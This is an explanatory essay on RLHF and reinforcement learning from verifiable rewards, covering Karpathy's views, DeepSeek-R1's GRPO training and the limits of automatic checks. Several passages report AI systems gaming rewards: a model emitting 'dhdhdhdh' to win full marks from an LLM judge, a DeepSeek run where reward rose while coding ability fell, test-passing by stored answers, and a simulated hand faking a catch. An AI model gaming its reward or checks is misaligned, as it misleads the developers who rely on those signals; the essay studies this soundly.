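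Lambert had defended style on similar grounds in May 2024, three months before Karpathy's post. He wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that if RLHF simply makes language models more fun, "that is delivered value". His example was Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which did very well on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. People generally attributed its success to its personality. In his textbook, Lambert adds that style is why a retold story can become a new bestseller.

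Meta's next generation of models shows the limits of this defence. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recounts how Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The version on the site was an experimental model tuned for the voters, and it wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released ranked far lower. Even where approval is close to the goal, a quick vote between two answers doesn't quite measure whether people are glad to use a model every day.

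Preference training can also improve more than style. Lambert reports that in Tülu 3, an open model he helped build, the preference stage improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following beyond the level reached by supervised fine-tuning. He says the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 saw similarly broad gains. These results are evidence against the view that RLHF only changes how a model presents what it already knows.

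It counts less against Karpathy, who thought RLHF useful and doubted only how far it could go. All three recipes used DPO, so they show the value of preference data more than the power of RL on a learned reward. The gains are not automatic either. Lambert quotes a 2023 report from Qwen's developers, who found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores, and he warns that heavy preference training can improve chat at the expense of mathematics and coding. In his RLHF Book, he describes preference training as largely about style, with "a smaller bump in capabilities".

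### Replies to the post and earlier debates

Direct replies to Karpathy from other researchers are hard to find, as is any substantial Hacker News discussion. Coverage in August 2024 mostly relayed his argument. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) excerpted it without comment, and AI News ran a summary written by a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder gave a fuller account but did not quote anyone who disagreed. Its later article, *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM*, linked the post to an essay by Richard Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo papers. They argue that AI has to learn from its own experience and not just from human language and judgements.

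Writers on AI alignment had argued about the same weakness well before Karpathy did. In late 2022, participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, debated whether RLHF solves the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want. One participant dismissed RLHF as "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning". The wording is almost the reverse of Karpathy's slogan, but the complaint was similar: the name doesn't specify what the system is rewarded for, which in practice depends on hired raters who think about each task for a few seconds.

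Another participant defended RLHF as solving about 80% of the problem, but accepted that it fails where people themselves don't know the right answer. This participant thought the well-known case of a simulated hand that learned to wriggle in front of a ball, so that it appeared to have caught it, was a weak example because the trick was obvious in the video. A third was more worried about future systems whose actions would have consequences too complicated for people to understand. Karpathy had treated misleading human judgements as the lesser of his two problems, but these writers saw them as the main one.

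## What happened when language models got checkable rewards?

OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, about five weeks after Karpathy's post. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) called o1 the first demonstration of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or passing a software test, so developers need neither labellers nor a reward model.

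In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained one model with checkable rewards alone and then a second, more usable one with a mixture of rewards.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

DeepSeek's training data include a competition problem about a sum that depends on a positive whole number n. With some work, a solver can show that the sum's smallest possible value is √(n⁴ + 289). The task is to find the only n that makes this value a whole number. The answer is 12, since 12⁴ + 289 = 145².

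In RLVR, the language model writes many separate attempts at such a problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Each attempt contains reasoning followed by a final answer in an agreed place, such as a box. A short program compares the boxed number with 12 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for following the format, but did not grade the reasoning.

The RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

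advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, so their rewards differ only in accuracy, and 4 reach the correct answer, 12. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A rare success counts for more: if only one attempt had reached 12, its advantage would be 3.87. Because GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, it doesn't need the second large network that PPO, the older algorithm, uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

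If all 16 attempts follow the format but give wrong answers, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. Guo and colleagues think that pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code gave their model this ability, and that RL then picked out the better solutions.

### More than ten thousand steps

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning and called the result R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. In early 2025 these results were close to o1's, though AIME is no longer hard for the best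 models.

Memorisation probably does not explain the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after the pretrained model's data ended in July 2024. The data could still include AIME 2024 questions, since that exam took place before the cutoff and DeepSeek's filter for leaked test questions could miss paraphrases.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

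R1-Zero was also unusually free to move away from its starting point. Guo and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty, β, at only 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. When Ono and colleagues used the same β with a learned reward, quality collapsed, though the two settings are not strictly comparable because the rewards are on different scales. R1-Zero trained for longer than the few hundred or few thousand steps Karpathy gave as the limit for RLHF, and it was still improving late in the run.

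### Four hundred steps of preference

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek decided against also using a neural reward model for mathematics and code. They had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large RL runs, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Karpathy had given the first of these reasons from general principles rather than experience.

But R1-Zero made a poor assistant. Its replies were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) preferred them in only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests. For R1, the model meant for the public, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a final RL stage of 1,700 steps. That stage kept the automatic checks for reasoning problems and used a reward model for general requests only in the last 400 steps. Guo and colleagues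 found that more steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives another reason for training on preferences last: the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust enough to withstand it.

The researchers got those preferences from another DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. The model judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers.

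R1's last stage of training supports Karpathy's view that preference training is useful. On two tests of general requests, R1's win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6% (AlpacaEval) and from 75.6% to 92.3% (ArenaHard). Its AIME score barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.8%. The two general tests probably exaggerate the benefit, because an LLM grades both and DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

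### Karpathy's changing view of RL

Karpathy did not see RLVR as the breakthrough he had hoped for. In the summer of 2025 he said he was bearish on RL and called reward functions "super sus", meaning suspect, The Decoder reported. He thought rewards were easy to game and badly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. But he still ranked RL above imitating human answers and expected its use to grow substantially.

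He explained his view in October 2025 in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said RL was "terrible" but everything before it was "much worse". In his example, a model attempts a math problem a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. RL reinforces everything in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. He used the phrase "sucking supervision through a straw" to describe how the algorithm gets a single number from a minute of work and spreads it over the whole attempt.

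*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield of RL at one bit of information for thousands or even millions of tokens, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from every token. Even that figure is generous, because one bit is the most a pass-or-fail check can provide, reached only when the model has an even chance of passing. If the model passes once in 16 attempts, each result carries about a third of a bit on average.

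This complaint was new, since Karpathy's 2024 objection was about where RLHF's reward came from. Even a perfect reward gives a model little to learn from if it only scores the final outcome. A Go program that learned only from who won would have the same problem. AlphaGo Zero partly avoided it because its search gave the network a move to learn from at every turn.

Developers could give a model more feedback on each solution by rewarding every step, and Karpathy said that many laboratories were trying to do this with LLM judges. He objected, much as he had in 2024, that a model can learn to exploit such a judge. He described a training run on math problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, although the model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on this string and gave it full marks.

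He still expected a retrained judge to have adversarial examples, but he now thought a few rounds of retraining would probably make them harder to find. He was more pessimistic about how long training against a judge could last, and guessed 10 or 20 steps. He offered no measurements, and the guess looks too low as a general rule because DeepSeek had got 400 useful steps from its reward model.

Karpathy was much more positive two months later, in his review of 2025. He wrote that RLVR uses "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", which allow much longer optimisation than RLHF. He credited it with most of that year's progress in capability, noting that models had stayed about the same size but their RL runs had become much longer. This is close to what he had predicted in 2024 for a language model with a real reward, at least in areas where one exists.

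In April 2026 he used the same idea to explain why AI had improved faster at coding than at writing. In a post quoted by Willison, he said that a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code, either passes or fails, while writing is much harder to judge. He added that businesses pay more for coding, so laboratories put most of their effort there. Because that effort could also widen the gap between coding and writing, the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the reward matters.

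Later that month, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) went further, saying that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent and that a "council of LLM judges" might give "something reasonable" for writing. A language model tidied the transcript, so these may not be his exact words. Six months earlier he had said that RL would almost certainly find ways to fool any LLM judge, so this is his clearest change of mind. Nobody had yet shown that such a council works for everything. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, rumours of a "universal verifier" from OpenAI circulated in mid-2025, but nothing concrete had come of them by the following spring.

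### Can a model game a checkable reward?

A program that checks for the number 12 has no preferences to exploit, so "dhdhdhdh" earns no reward however long training goes on. Karpathy's term "non-gameable" is right in this sense. ByteDance's experiment supports him, since only the tasks with automatic checks were still improving when training ended.

But a correct check can still be incomplete. The check for 12 accepts only the right answer, but it doesn't cover how the model got there, so a faulty argument that ends in 12 gets the same reward as a sound one. Guessing rarely works on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, but on a yes-or-no question half of all guesses would get the reward.

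R1-Zero mixed languages because its reward did not depend on whether people could follow its reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the added reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but lowered coding scores slightly.

Software tests leave larger gaps. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass even though it can't sort. The expected results are all correct, but they cover only three cases. A test that expected a wrongly sorted list would be a different problem, because correct programs would fail it.

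Karpathy found a subtler gap while building MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus. His coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, wrote code that credited purchases by matching the email address on the payment with the one on the user's Google account. A customer who used two different addresses might pay and never receive the credits. A test that used the same address for both would have missed the problem. Karpathy also complained that working code from these models can be bloated, copy-pasted and brittle. He suspected that training rewarded elegance poorly or not at all.

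Developers can repair such gaps more easily than a reward model's errors because they can read a test and see what it leaves out, which nobody can do with a reward model that has billions of parameters. They can then have a computer generate a thousand more lists, and each new list makes stored answers less useful.

Developers can also misuse a sound check. In the same review where he called verifiable rewards non-gameable, Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks. Almost all benchmarks are checkable, so laboratories can build training tasks that closely resemble them. "Training on the test set is a new art form", he wrote. Even when all of a model's answers are right, its score can overstate what it can do elsewhere. Checkable rewards are therefore harder to game than RLHF, but calling them "non-gameable" in general is too strong.

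### The four hard cases again

Of the four tasks Karpathy listed in 2024 as lacking an obvious reward, rewriting Java in Python is the easiest to check, since a developer can run both programs on thousands of inputs and reward the model when the outputs match. Karpathy relied on much the same safeguard in 2025, when he used language models to help rewrite a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from Python into Rust. He was fairly new to Rust, but he told Patel that he felt safer because he fully understood the Python version and had tests. Matching outputs doesn't show whether the new code is pleasant to read.

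His second task was a slightly ambiguous question about pip, the tool that installs Python packages. A developer can recreate the failed installation in a container, a disposable copy of a computer's software, then follow the model's advice and check whether the package loads. Rewarding a good response to the ambiguity is harder. If the question fits two faults, the container will reproduce only one of them, and a lucky guess will score better than a sensible request for more detail.

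A rubric, a written list of specific points for a judge to mark, can help with this. One point could be whether the model asked for the missing detail. Rubrics also suit summaries, which have no single correct wording. The points might be that the summary gives the article's main finding, adds nothing that isn't in the article, and stays under 100 words. A program can count the words, and an LLM judge can compare the claims with the article.

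Answers to narrow questions depend less on the judge's taste than a verdict on whether a summary is good. DeepSeek used a judge in a similar way to select training examples, showing it the known answer and asking only whether the model's answer was correct. But the judge is still a neural network, and at ByteDance even a judge that had the correct answers eventually stopped helping. A rubric can also be incomplete, so a summary could satisfy every point and still be tedious to read.

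Telling a joke remains the hardest task to reward. A council of language models could rate jokes, but their ratings would be a vibe check and might not match what people find funny. Variety is also a problem. In the October interview, Karpathy said that ChatGPT had only "like three jokes". He did not blame the reward for this, but if each joke is scored separately and the same three always score well, the reward does not encourage the model to produce others.

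### How far does RLVR reach?

RLVR began where checks are easiest. According to *The State Of LLMs 2025*, developers were still applying it mainly to mathematics and code at the end of 2025. The results in code soon became obvious. Willison quotes Karpathy saying in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By June, Karpathy was saying that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap". He was talking about a model from Anthropic, where he then worked, but he had been just as blunt about the failures of coding agents the previous autumn.

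Automatic checks also help after training. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had a coding agent try to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. The agent ran about 120 experiments, using 974 unit tests to make sure nothing had broken, and made the software 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison credits the test suite with making this kind of work possible.

But RL needs more than a clear reward. In November 2025 Karpathy named three conditions: the model must be able to restart from the same state, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Go meets all three. DeepSeek had already struggled to meet the second in software engineering, where slow tests kept it from using RL on a large scale.

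Patel developed this point in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why AI had improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding, even though the results of tasks such as placing an order are easy to check. One of his answers was that a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a program, but Amazon will block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, which he thought took a lot of labour but would become easier as AI got better at coding. They can't do the same for an election or a new company. A candidate can't run the same campaign a thousand times, even though an election has as clear a winner as a game of Go.

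The laboratories hope they will not need to. Patel describes their bet as training a model on millions of checkable tasks until it learns general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that also work where no check exists. He says whether RLVR generalises that well is an open empirical question. DeepSeek's intermediate models offer some early evidence. A round of RL made up mostly of reasoning problems raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. The same round had mixed effects on general requests. The AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

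That was a small amount of RL by the standards of 2026, and Patel expects later models to carry over more. He thinks RLVR has made them competent enough to start work on unfamiliar problems, and that they will then have to learn from the work. He suggests this might begin with a person working with an AI for a week and then giving it a thumbs up or thumbs down.
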